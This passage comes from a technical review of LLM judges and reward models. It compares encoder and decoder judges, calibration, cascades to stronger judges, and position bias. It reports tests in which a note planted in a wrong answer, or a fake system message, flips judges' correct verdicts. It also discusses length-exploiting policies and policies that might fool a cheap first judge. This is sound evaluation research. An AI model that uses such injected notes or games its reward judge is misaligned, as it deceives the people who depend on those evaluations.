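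The training labels also complicate the comparison, because every decoder in the table was on the panel whose votes were used to train the encoders. A majority vote can be more accurate than most of the panel's members, so an encoder that imitates the vote can outscore an individual member without any advantage from its architecture. Training a small decoder on the same votes would have tested this. Ettin includes decoders of the right sizes, but the study didn't use them.

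Jeon and colleagues also tested the encoders on items where the panel largely agreed, and F1 rose to between 0.80 and 0.90. They conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders more than architecture does. But items on which judges agree also tend to be easy, and selecting them guarantees the panel's yes-or-no judges a precision of 1.000. The higher F1 scores therefore partly measure how well the encoders agree with their teacher models.

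According to the paper, the encoders have more stable "calibration", by which it means the share of items that a judge flags. This is not the usual meaning of calibration, and the paper reports no ECE or Brier score. The claim is doubtful even under the paper's definition, because the larger encoder flagged 13.4% of items when fewer than 5% were labelled harmful, while the prompted Claude Sonnet judge flagged 5.1%.

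Some attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and have the model combine its answers at the end. The encoders received only the final question and response. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful items from these attacks and the larger one missed 11.6%, though the larger encoder's lower threshold for flagging presumably accounts for some of the improvement.

### Judging against a reference answer

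Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison on a judging task in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. Their judge receives a question, a candidate answer and a correct reference answer, and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. They fine-tuned EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, and the decoder Qwen3-0.6B on the same dataset of about a million examples, with the same amount of training compute. A larger decoder supplied the labels, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

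The encoder was more accurate on 12 of 15 tasks. It led on all seven tasks that appeared in training, by an average of 2.3 points. On the other eight, it led by an average of 3.5 points but was less accurate on three: CoQA and DROP, which require finding answers in a passage, and ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems. Its largest lead was on the difficult science questions of GPQA, where it scored 93.5% and the decoder scored 82.0%.

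This is decent evidence that a small encoder works better than a small decoder, but the two backbones had different pretraining. The decoder is also almost three times as large, so with equal compute it processed only about a third as many training examples. Without any fine-tuning, decoders of 12 to 14 billion parameters did about as well as the encoder. Letting the decoders reason before the verdict didn't improve their accuracy.

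Having a reference answer makes the task much easier than ordinary reward modeling. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained the encoder without the question, its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on mathematics and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice. For these tasks, the judge mainly has to decide whether two answers match rather than solve the problem. On questions about a passage, however, accuracy fell by 5 points without the question.

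A judge in RLAIF also has to score responses unlike those it trained on. Leaving a model family's answers out of training usually lowered the encoder's score on that family by a point or less. A change in answer format lowered the score more. On passage questions with free-form answers, an encoder trained on fixed-format answers scored 84.3%, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers.

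The encoder's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated without adjustment, and nearly perfectly calibrated with a temperature of 1.75. The original probabilities were somewhat overconfident, since this temperature divides the log-odds by 1.75, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.84. There is no matching result for the fine-tuned decoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether encoders are better calibrated than decoders.

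PrefBERT extends the use of references to open-ended writing and to policy training. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT by training ModernBERT, a 150-million-parameter encoder, on 19,000 responses rated for quality from 1 to 5. PrefBERT receives a reference and a response but not the prompt, and predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used GRPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter policy separately with each of four rewards, which were PrefBERT, GRM, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. GRM is a 3-billion-parameter decoder trained on 80,000 preference pairs, and it scores responses without a reference. ROUGE-L measures the response's word overlap with the reference, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of the two texts.

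| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRM (decoder, no reference) | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT (encoder, reference) | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| BERTScore (reference) | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L (reference) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained against PrefBERT, an encoder, and GRM, a decoder, as equally good. Human raters strongly preferred the PrefBERT policy, mainly because training against GRM had made the responses very long. By step 60, the GRM policy's responses were already reaching the 1,024-token limit.

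The ROUGE-L result suggests that the reference is the main reason for this. ROUGE-L measures word overlap without a neural network, yet its policy received a human rating of 3.31, close to PrefBERT's 3.36 and far above GRM's 2.55. Comparing responses with a reference of ordinary length discourages responses several times as long, whichever model or formula makes the comparison. PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is larger in GPT-4's ratings, and humans rated 51% of its policy's responses 4 or higher, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L. Training on quality ratings therefore probably helps, but the experiment doesn't show that an encoder resists exploitation better than a decoder.

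The human evaluation is small, with 150 prompts and four of the paper's own authors as raters, though they didn't know which model had written each response. It also contains an error, because the PrefBERT policy's reported average rating of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The policy may also have picked up a stylistic habit, since 81% of its responses used Markdown formatting, up from 29% before training.

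### The comparison that is still missing

Encoders look most useful where the criterion is fixed, labelled examples are plentiful and the input contains most of the information required for the judgement. Matching answers to a reference fits this description best. A first-pass safety filter fits it reasonably well if a stronger judge handles the uncertain cases. The case for encoders is weaker in general chat and on hard problems without a reference, where judging may require knowledge or reasoning that small encoders lack.

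The next table lists what differs between the encoder and the decoder in each comparison, apart from attention and pretraining objective.

| Comparison | Size | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder and decoder on MNLI | same | same | same | same |
| TinyRM and the 70B decoder | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| ESFP-RM and generative judges | differs | differs | unclear | differs |
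| Ettin encoders and LlamaGuard | differs | differs | differs | similar |
| BERT-as-a-Judge and Qwen3-0.6B | differs | differs | same | same |
| PrefBERT and GRM | differs | differs | differs | differs |

Only the Ettin comparison on MNLI holds everything but the architecture fixed, and MNLI isn't a judging task. A direct test would be to fine-tune an Ettin encoder and its matching decoder on the same preference pairs, with the same input and a linear head on each, and then train policies against both. Including the converted models would help show whether any difference comes from the attention pattern during judging or from the earlier pretraining. All the models are public, but none of these studies included that experiment, and no comparable pair exists at the sizes most developers now use for judges.

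## Audits of confidence: which judges know when they are wrong

Developers usually choose among finished judges. Running many of them on the same items shows how accurate each judge is and how far a developer can trust its probabilities. It can't isolate the effect of attention, because the judges also differ in backbone, training data and readout. Subramanian (2026) ran such an audit on 14 single-pass decision models and four generative judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*.

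### Where the confidence comes from

A judge's confidence can come from a trained head, the probability of a verdict token, a number the judge writes in its answer, or agreement among repeated verdicts. None of these is guaranteed to match how often the judge is right.

The gap between a scalar reward model's scores can greatly overstate how likely its verdict is to be right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They accepted its verdict whenever its two scores differed by at least 4 and used OpenAI's GPT-6 for the other pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 means the higher-scoring response has a 98.2% chance of being preferred. On 270 JudgeBench pairs, the rule accepted about 91 of Skywork's verdicts, and the combination got 18 fewer pairs right than GPT-6 alone. Because GPT-6 judged the other pairs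 in both cases, the loss must come from the accepted verdicts. At least about 20% of those were therefore wrong, while the formula implies less than 2%. Part of this discrepancy may arise because Skywork learned preferences and JudgeBench tests correctness.

Verdict-token probabilities can be just as poor when the model hasn't been trained as a judge. Subramanian took them from Qwen3.5-4B-Base and found an ECE of 0.204 and a Brier score of 0.309, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%.

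Large chat models that state a probability were better calibrated in the same audit, with ECE between 0.038 and 0.087, but their calibration depends on the task. Li and colleagues also asked judges to find hallucinations in 200 free-form responses without reference text. GPT-5.4 stated an average confidence of 0.96 but agreed with the human labels on 56% of the responses. Jev, TypeSafe's hosted decision model, had an average confidence of 0.91 and agreed on 53.5%. Jev's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

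There is less evidence on agreement among samples. Repeating a request is uninformative if the judge is nearly deterministic. Jev gave the same verdict in all 96 repeated requests, though it gets about a fifth of JudgeBench wrong. Swapping the order of the two answers is more informative. Li and colleagues found that the swap changed 46% of Jev's verdicts with confidence below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 with confidence of 0.9 or more. Jev's probabilities therefore already reflect most of its sensitivity to order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence does not, since 52% of its changed verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.817 to 0.905, but averaging Jev's barely changed its AUROC.

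### Why the mean can beat the most likely verdict

When a judge returns a probability distribution over scores, there is more than one way to turn it into a single number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the mean, which weights every possible score by its probability. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 9 gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The two answers tie at 7 on the most likely score, but A wins by 7.4 to 6.6 on the mean.

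The study tested four judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, and ties explain most of this advantage. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean got 69% of those pairs right, 19 points more than the 50% credited for ties, which should raise overall accuracy by 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points. The actual gain was 7.1 points, from 72.2% to 79.3%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts a gain of 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0.

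Coarse scales also make newer judges less accurate. Subramanian had Claude Opus 5.5 score 16 responses to each prompt, with reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10.2 responses shared the top score, and the top-ranked response was correct for 67.3% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 100, an average of 1.9 responses shared the top score, and accuracy rose to 90.7%. GRPO gives tied responses equal advantages, so training with a coarse scale would not favor the better responses among those tied.

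Writing out reasoning before scoring tends to narrow a judge's score distribution. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation before the score cut the standard deviation of pointwise scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning, so the final token reflects only the uncertainty that remains afterward.

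Suppose half of the analyses a judge might write end in a clear 8 and the other half in a clear 4. Across all analyses, the score has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. After any single analysis, the standard deviation is close to zero and the mean is either 8 or 4. The variance has moved into the choice of analysis:

Var(score) = average of Var(score | analysis) + Var(mean score | analysis).

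The verdict token after one analysis shows only the first term. Sampling many analyses and averaging their scores would recover the second term but would take much more compute. The study did not test this.

When judges gave scores, leaving out the explanation improved the accuracy of the mean in 30 of 40 cases. But small judges needed the explanation when they chose the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The study used models from 2024 and one short reasoning prompt per format, so its accuracy results don't carry over to current models that reason at length.

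### Fourteen decision models and four generative judges

Subramanian gave all 18 judges the same rubric. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. When comparing pairs of answers, they output only a verdict and a probability. The table's first three result columns give accuracy in percent. "Swap" is the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed. "Note" is the share of correct verdicts that flipped when the wrong answer ended with a note to the evaluator that the answer had been verified.

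| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench | JudgeBench with reference | RewardBench 2 | ECE | Swap | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 27B | 83.7 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 0.024 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| d1-ultra | not given | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 0.030 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| Mercury-Decide | not given | 79.7 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 0.067 | 12.9 | 49.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | not public | 82.3 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 0.019 | 11.4 | 23.3 |
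| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27B | 81.1 | 93.1 | 76.3 | 0.038 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| d1 | not given | 77.6 | 92.3 | 77.7 | 0.031 | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | not given | 74.6 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 0.039 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Span-02 | 26B | 77.1 | 87.1 | 70.0 | 0.102 | 17.4 | 20.2 |
| DReX v2.0 | 35B | 77.4 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 0.060 | 28.9 | 27.8 |
| Clef | 27B | 76.0 | 91.0 | 73.7 | 0.132 | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5B | 70.0 | 91.4 | 64.3 | 0.041 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
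| DReX v1.5 | 9B | 69.1 | 90.3 | 63.3 | 0.112 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Clef-flash | 9B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 60.3 | 0.093 | 26.9 | 40.4 |
| Kev-4B | 4B | 66.6 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 0.058 | 38.6 | 32.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | not given | 70.1 | – | 76.2 | 0.056 | 29.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | not given | 84.4 | – | 82.7 | 0.075 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | not given | 93.1 | – | 87.8 | 0.038 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | not given | 94.7 | – | 88.5 | 0.087 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

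Jev has the lowest ECE, and three other decision models also have a lower ECE than any generative judge. The reasoning judges' ECE is not directly comparable, though. The numbers of judgments imply that it covers only JudgeBench and LLMBar (a test of instruction following), while the figures for the 14 decision models and the other two generative judges also cover MT-Bench and RM-Bench.

The judges rank differently by Brier score. Jev's is 0.119, worse than those of GPT-5.6 without reasoning (0.103), GPT-5.6 with reasoning (0.068) and Opus (0.061), and better only than Haiku's (0.160). Most of the difference between Jev and GPT-5.6 without reasoning comes from accuracy. If these two judges always reported their average accuracy as their confidence, their Brier scores would be about 0.13 and 0.11. A low ECE therefore doesn't imply that a judge gives the most accurate verdicts. These figures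 also cover only choices between two answers, not the pointwise scores that policy training often uses or responses from a policy in training.

Five decision models (DReX-Max, d1-ultra, Mercury-Decide, Jev and pplx-decider) did not differ significantly in accuracy from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on any of five benchmarks. But the estimated differences ranged from −6.6 to +4.3 points, so the tests were too small to show that the judges are equally accurate. On JudgeBench, the best decision model trails the two reasoning judges by 8 to 10 points, but on RewardBench 2, DReX-Max is within 2 points of both.

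Results on other tasks were also mixed. Six decision models correlated slightly better with human helpfulness ratings than any generative judge did (0.445 to 0.498, against 0.43 to 0.44), but the confidence intervals overlapped. On inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, Jev and pplx-decider trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

General leaderboards for decision models are only a rough guide to judging ability. Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 between scores on one leaderboard, the Jev Decision Index, and judging accuracy across 12 models. Li and colleagues used an earlier edition of the same leaderboard and found a rank correlation of 0.12 across 17 open models. All 17 ranked in its top 22, while Subramanian's 12 ranged from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to some of the leaders. The leaderboard may therefore separate weak models from strong ones without ranking the strong ones correctly.

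### The effect of a reference answer

For the reference column, GPT-5.6 used reasoning to write one short answer per prompt, and each decision model judged whether a response's final answer agreed with it. With this reference, 11 of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, statistically tied with both reasoning judges. Pplx-flash, which has 4.5 billion parameters, gained 21 points. As in the BERT-as-a-Judge experiments, the choice of judge matters much less with a reference because the judge only has to compare answers, not solve a hard problem.

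A judge can use one reference for every response to a prompt, which suits methods such as GRPO. In a test on PPE, each judge picked the best of 16 responses to problems with a single correct answer. Jev with a reference picked a correct response for 90.8% of prompts, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning for 91.2%. Each prompt cost $0.0051 with Jev, for one reference and sixteen calls, and $0.0827 with GPT-5.6.

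The method fails when there is no single right answer to match. On RewardBench 2, it lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%. On that benchmark's tests of precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response.

### What the architecture does and doesn't explain

All 14 decision models have the same interface, but their accuracy on JudgeBench varies by 18 points, about the same as the gap between Kev-4B and GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% to 12.9% of verdicts for the five strongest models and 38.6% for Kev-4B. The note to the evaluator reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

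Good calibration on ordinary items doesn't protect against such notes. Jev has the best ECE, yet the note reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. When Jev assessed each response separately with a checklist, the figure fell to 4.9%. But the checklist made DReX-Max more vulnerable to a fake system message, with reversals rising from 5.1% to 21.7%.

Size doesn't explain these differences either. DReX-Max, pplx-decider and Clef all have 27 billion parameters, but the note reversed 0%, 4.7% and 17.7% of their correct verdicts, respectively, and their ECE ranges from 0.024 to 0.132. Training seems to matter more. Li and colleagues tested nine decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, which scored between 85.2% and 89.0% on a pool of three benchmarks. Without decision training, the same backbone scored 83.5% when read through its label probabilities.

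The audits provide little evidence about the effect of attention direction, because few of the architectures are public. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, training method or data. Neither audit included GLiDE, whose attention is partly bidirectional. Laya, the bidirectional encoder that Brom audited, scored near chance on preference pairs, but its base checkpoint accepts only 512 tokens. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that this limit cut off text in 99% of JudgeBench items, so Laya's low score there may reflect missing text as much as architecture.

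Kev-4B allows a more controlled comparison because its design is public. It adds a small set of trained weights and an option-selecting head to Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Subramanian compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, the chat model from the same base. Without reasoning, Kev-4B scored 66.6% on JudgeBench and the chat model scored 65.6%. The chat model was more sensitive to order, which changed 43.1% of its verdicts. The note reversed 77.3% of the chat model's correct verdicts, compared with 32.2% of Kev-4B's. Chat models can therefore be vulnerable to notes too.

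With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the same chat model scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, the same as GPT-5.6 scored without reasoning. Its weights had not changed, so size can't explain the 18-point gain. This is strong evidence that Kev-4B's weakness on hard correctness questions comes mainly from missing reasoning. Judging with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while Kev-4B needed 0.7 seconds. Larger backbones and better training can close part of the gap without reasoning, since the three 27-billion-parameter models score between 76.0% and 83.7%.

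### Where high confidence stops being informative

Li and colleagues compared an earlier version, Jev 1.13, with sixteen other judges. Jev matched GPT-6 on RewardBench, at 92.5%, but scored 78.6% on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 scored 93.1%. It did about as well as GPT-6 where the text contains what the judge needs, as with refusals of harmful requests or answers that come with evidence. It scored 7 to 28 points lower where the judge has to work something out, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

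Jev's confidence mostly reflected this weakness. On RewardBench, 77% of its verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 2.1% of those were wrong. On JudgeBench, only 39% were that confident, and 6.5% of those were wrong. A calibrated judge could be wrong on up to 10% of such verdicts, so Jev was not overconfident in this range. At the same stated confidence, GPT-6 was wrong on 3.5% of verdicts on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench.

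Jev's confidence was less reliable when style was misleading. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the wrong answer is the more elaborately written one. With probabilities averaged over both orders, Jev was wrong on 26 of the 151 hard pairs (17%) where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, and on 12% of those where it was between 0.95 and 0.99. When the two answers had the same style, both error rates were about 5%. On hard pairs, Jev's confidence remained reliable only at 0.99 or more, with 5 errors in 354 pairs.

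Calibration also has little value when the verdicts are poor. Nandakishore tested CLM, an 8-billion-parameter decision model that selects answers by the similarity of their embeddings. CLM scored between 47.5% and 59.3% on two-option tests, and its raw confidence was 24 to 40 points too high. Dividing its log-odds by a temperature of 20.1 lowered the ECE to 0.062 or less on every benchmark. That temperature turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.56, which is close to chance when there are two options.

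Because CLM scores each answer independently, swapping the order of the answers changed only 0.02% of its verdicts, all of them exact ties. Swapping changed 21.9% of the verdicts from Qwen3-8B, a generative judge in the same study. Despite this consistency, CLM's verdicts here were close to random.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

A developer can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap judge evaluates every item and a stronger, more expensive judge re-evaluates only those where the first judge's confidence falls below a threshold. The stronger judge's verdict then replaces the first.

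In the cascade of Li and colleagues, Jev judged each pair in both orders, and pairs with an average confidence below 0.9 went to GPT-6. Per 1,000 judgments, Jev cost $0.044 and GPT-6 cost $12.18. If a share e of the pairs goes to GPT-6, then

cost per 1,000 pairs = 2 × $0.044 + e × $12.18.

On RewardBench, e was 24.8%, which gives a cost of $3.11, about a quarter of the price of GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, e was 64.8%, which gives a cost of $7.98, about two thirds of the price. The measured savings were slightly smaller because the fee varies by item.

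Whether the cascade is more accurate than GPT-6 alone depends on the pairs where it accepts Jev's verdict. On JudgeBench, the cascade accepted 95 of Jev's 270 verdicts and gave two fewer correct answers than GPT-6 alone. On RewardBench, Jev made fewer errors than GPT-6 on the accepted pairs, so the cascade beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points. The table also includes cascades from Subramanian's audit, which used Opus with reasoning as the stronger judge. Accuracies are in percent, and cost is relative to using the stronger judge for every pair.

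| Judges | Test | Escalated | First judge alone | Cascade | Stronger judge alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, GPT-6 | RewardBench | 25% | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 27% |
| Jev 1.13, GPT-6 | JudgeBench | 65% | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 67% |
| Jev 1.14, Opus | LLMBar | 10% | 87.5 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 15% |
| Jev 1.14, Opus | JudgeBench | 60% | 81.5 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 62% |
| Jev 1.14, Opus | RewardBench 2 | 0% | 82.0 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 2% |
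| Kev-4B, Opus | LLMBar | 80% | 78.2 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 83% |
| Kev-4B, Opus | RewardBench 2 | 16% | 68.5 | 73.4 | 90.5 | 17% |

Jev and Opus would have scored 89.2% on JudgeBench if a random 60% of the pairs had been escalated, so choosing pairs by confidence added 3.1 points. Selective escalation saves much less when the first judge is weak. Kev-4B had to escalate 80% of LLMBar to come within a point of Opus. With CLM as the first judge, Nandakishore had to escalate 92% to 100% of items.

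In both RewardBench 2 rows, a threshold that looked safe on a small development set sent too few new items to Opus, and accuracy was 8.5 and 17 points lower than with Opus alone. Differences between workloads are just as large. Li and colleagues found that Jev could stay within half a point of GPT-6 on RewardBench with no escalation, but on JudgeBench it had to escalate 90% of items, with a threshold of 0.99.

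They therefore recommend about 100 labelled items from each new workload and a cautious rule for choosing the threshold. For each labelled item, let d be +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. With n items and a standard deviation s, a threshold passes if

mean(d) − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02.

Suppose a threshold of 0.9 loses two items out of 100 and gains none. The average loss is exactly 2 points, but the lower bound is −4.3 points, so the rule rejects that threshold and moves to a stricter one. In simulations with 96 labels, choosing by the average alone lost more than 2 points in 40% to 50% of draws. The lower-bound rule did so in about 5% of draws, and in 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench had separate thresholds.

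A live test on 570 pairs from two new workloads produced thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

Neither study used a cascade as a reward for training a policy, where two further problems could arise. If the first judge scores some responses to a prompt and the second scores the others, any difference between their scales affects the advantages. A policy could also learn to write responses on which the first judge is confidently wrong, and the cascade would never escalate those to the second judge.

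## Tests that change the input but not its quality

Unlike measuring a judge's accuracy, testing its consistency doesn't require knowing which answer is right. You change something that has no bearing on merit, such as the order of the answers or the spelling of a few words, and check whether the verdict stays the same. If the judge prefers A before the change and B afterward, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

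Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because a judge can be consistent without measuring quality. For example, a judge that always chose the answer with fewer commas would pass every order test and still be useless. These tests also require a change that doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Swapping their order certainly doesn't, but having a model rewrite them in a plainer style might.

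### Swapping two answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early version of the swap test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1 reached the same result both times on only 23.8% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and GPT-4 on 65.0%. Nearly all the inconsistent results favored whichever answer came first. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favored the second answer more often than the first (28.7% against 11.2%), so part of its bias was apparently toward the label "Assistant A".

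These numbers look worse than they would on ordinary data, because two answers from the same model to the same question tend to be about equally good. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspected the bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right attention of causal transformers, but left the question for later work.

*BayesJudge* reports more recent measurements on pairs of summaries of the same news article. The judges could also declare a tie, and they ran at temperature zero, which removes nearly all sampling noise. The table shows the number of pairs for which the order of the summaries changed the outcome.

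| Judge | Pairs affected by order | Second slot won both times | First slot won both times | Other changes | Estimated bias β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 | −0.57 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 | −2.35 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the same slot in both orders in 795 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second slot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows almost no position effect. Its estimated bias is statistically compatible with zero, although the second slot won 68 times and the first 38 times, a more uneven split than chance would usually produce.

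The last column makes the sizes easier to compare. *BayesJudge* also splits a judge's log-odds into a content part and a position part, and the position part here equals 2β. The judge prefers the same answer after the swap only if the content part is larger in magnitude than the position part. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the content part must exceed 4.7, which means the judge would have to be at least 99% sure without its bias. The equivalent figure is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This calculation leaves out ties and makes the simplifying assumption that a judge's bias is the same for every pair.

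### Position bias with only one answer

A pointwise judge receives only one answer, so it can't favor the first. But if its prompt contains a rubric, it could still favor a score option for its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight decoders on rubrics with five score options. They gave each judge every item ten times with the options rearranged, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

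On the news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last position, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral, at 20.3% for the first and 21.1% for the last.

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list also changes its score. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for a criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

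How much would this harm a policy? Every response to a prompt would normally meet the same rubric in the same order, so part of the bias cancels. Suppose a judge picks the last-listed score, say 5, in a fixed share p of cases and the correct score otherwise. Its average score is then

(1 − p) × correct score + p × 5.

This changes only the offset and scale of the scores, and GRPO removes both. A bias that varies between responses does harm the reward signal, as does relying on a single noisy score for each response.

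Xu and colleagues looked for such harm by ranking four responses per prompt twice, first using scores from one fixed option order and then using scores averaged over ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. That range probably overstates the effect of position bias. A judge at temperature zero gives nearly the same whole-number score each time it sees the same order, so several of the four responses will often tie for first place, and averaging over different orders breaks those ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

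Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength, and asking for step-by-step checking left it at 92%. Including two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, cut the bias to 66%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In GPT-OSS-20B, the bias fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort. Averaging scores over different orders works better, and the orders can be random. Compared with averaging over ten orders, three carefully balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings, and five gave 87%. The improvement was clear mainly for strongly biased judges.

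### Architecture or training

The causal mask and position encodings make position bias possible, as the theory of attention predicts, but they don't explain why similar judges differ so much. All the judges in these three studies are generative, yet some favor the first position, some favor the second, and a few hardly favor either. The direction has changed even within one developer's models, since Claude-v1 favored the first position and Claude-Haiku-4.5 favors the second.

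Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, provide more direct evidence because they trained the same network in several ways. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs to teach it to reason before giving a verdict. They tested each version on JudgeBench with the two responses in both orders. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

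| Version of the 8B judge | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 67.4 | 42.3 |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| Trained on both orders | 63.1 | 51.4 |
| Trained on both orders, with a reward for consistency | 52.3 | 64.6 |

A judge without position bias would score about the same in both columns. The untrained model scores 25 points higher in the original order, and the higher-scoring order then switches with each change in training. The gaps of 11 to 12 points are around four times the sampling error for 350 pairs. The architecture was the same throughout, so the training must have determined which position the judge favored.

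Training on judgments can also change how strong the bias is, though not on every task. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code. They report two accuracy figures. The first excludes pairs with inconsistent verdicts, and the second evidently counts those pairs as wrong, since it goes as low as 19%. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of all pairs whose verdict was valid and stayed the same when the two pieces were swapped.

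Two of the judges, Meta's chat model and Skywork Critic, build on Llama-3.1-70B, but only Skywork Critic had further training as a judge. On coding questions asked in a chat, the chat model gave a consistent verdict on 42% of pairs and Skywork Critic on 83%. The two were much closer on code completion (75% and 77%) and on edits to existing code (61% and 57%). Other specialized judges did badly in chat. Atla Selene 1 Mini, for example, was consistent on only 30% of pairs. Training as a judge therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, and a judge that is consistent on one task may not be on another.

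These comparisons don't rule out a contribution from the causal mask, because they don't include a bidirectional judge with the same training.

### What training for consistency gains

Showing a judge both orders during training did little on its own to reduce its sensitivity to order. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judges of Whitehouse and colleagues. "Both right" is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. "Flip or tie" is the share where a pairwise judge changes its verdict when the order changes, or where a pointwise judge gives both answers the same score.

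| Judge | PPE: both right | PPE: flip or tie | JudgeBench: both right | JudgeBench: flip or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Pairwise, one order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
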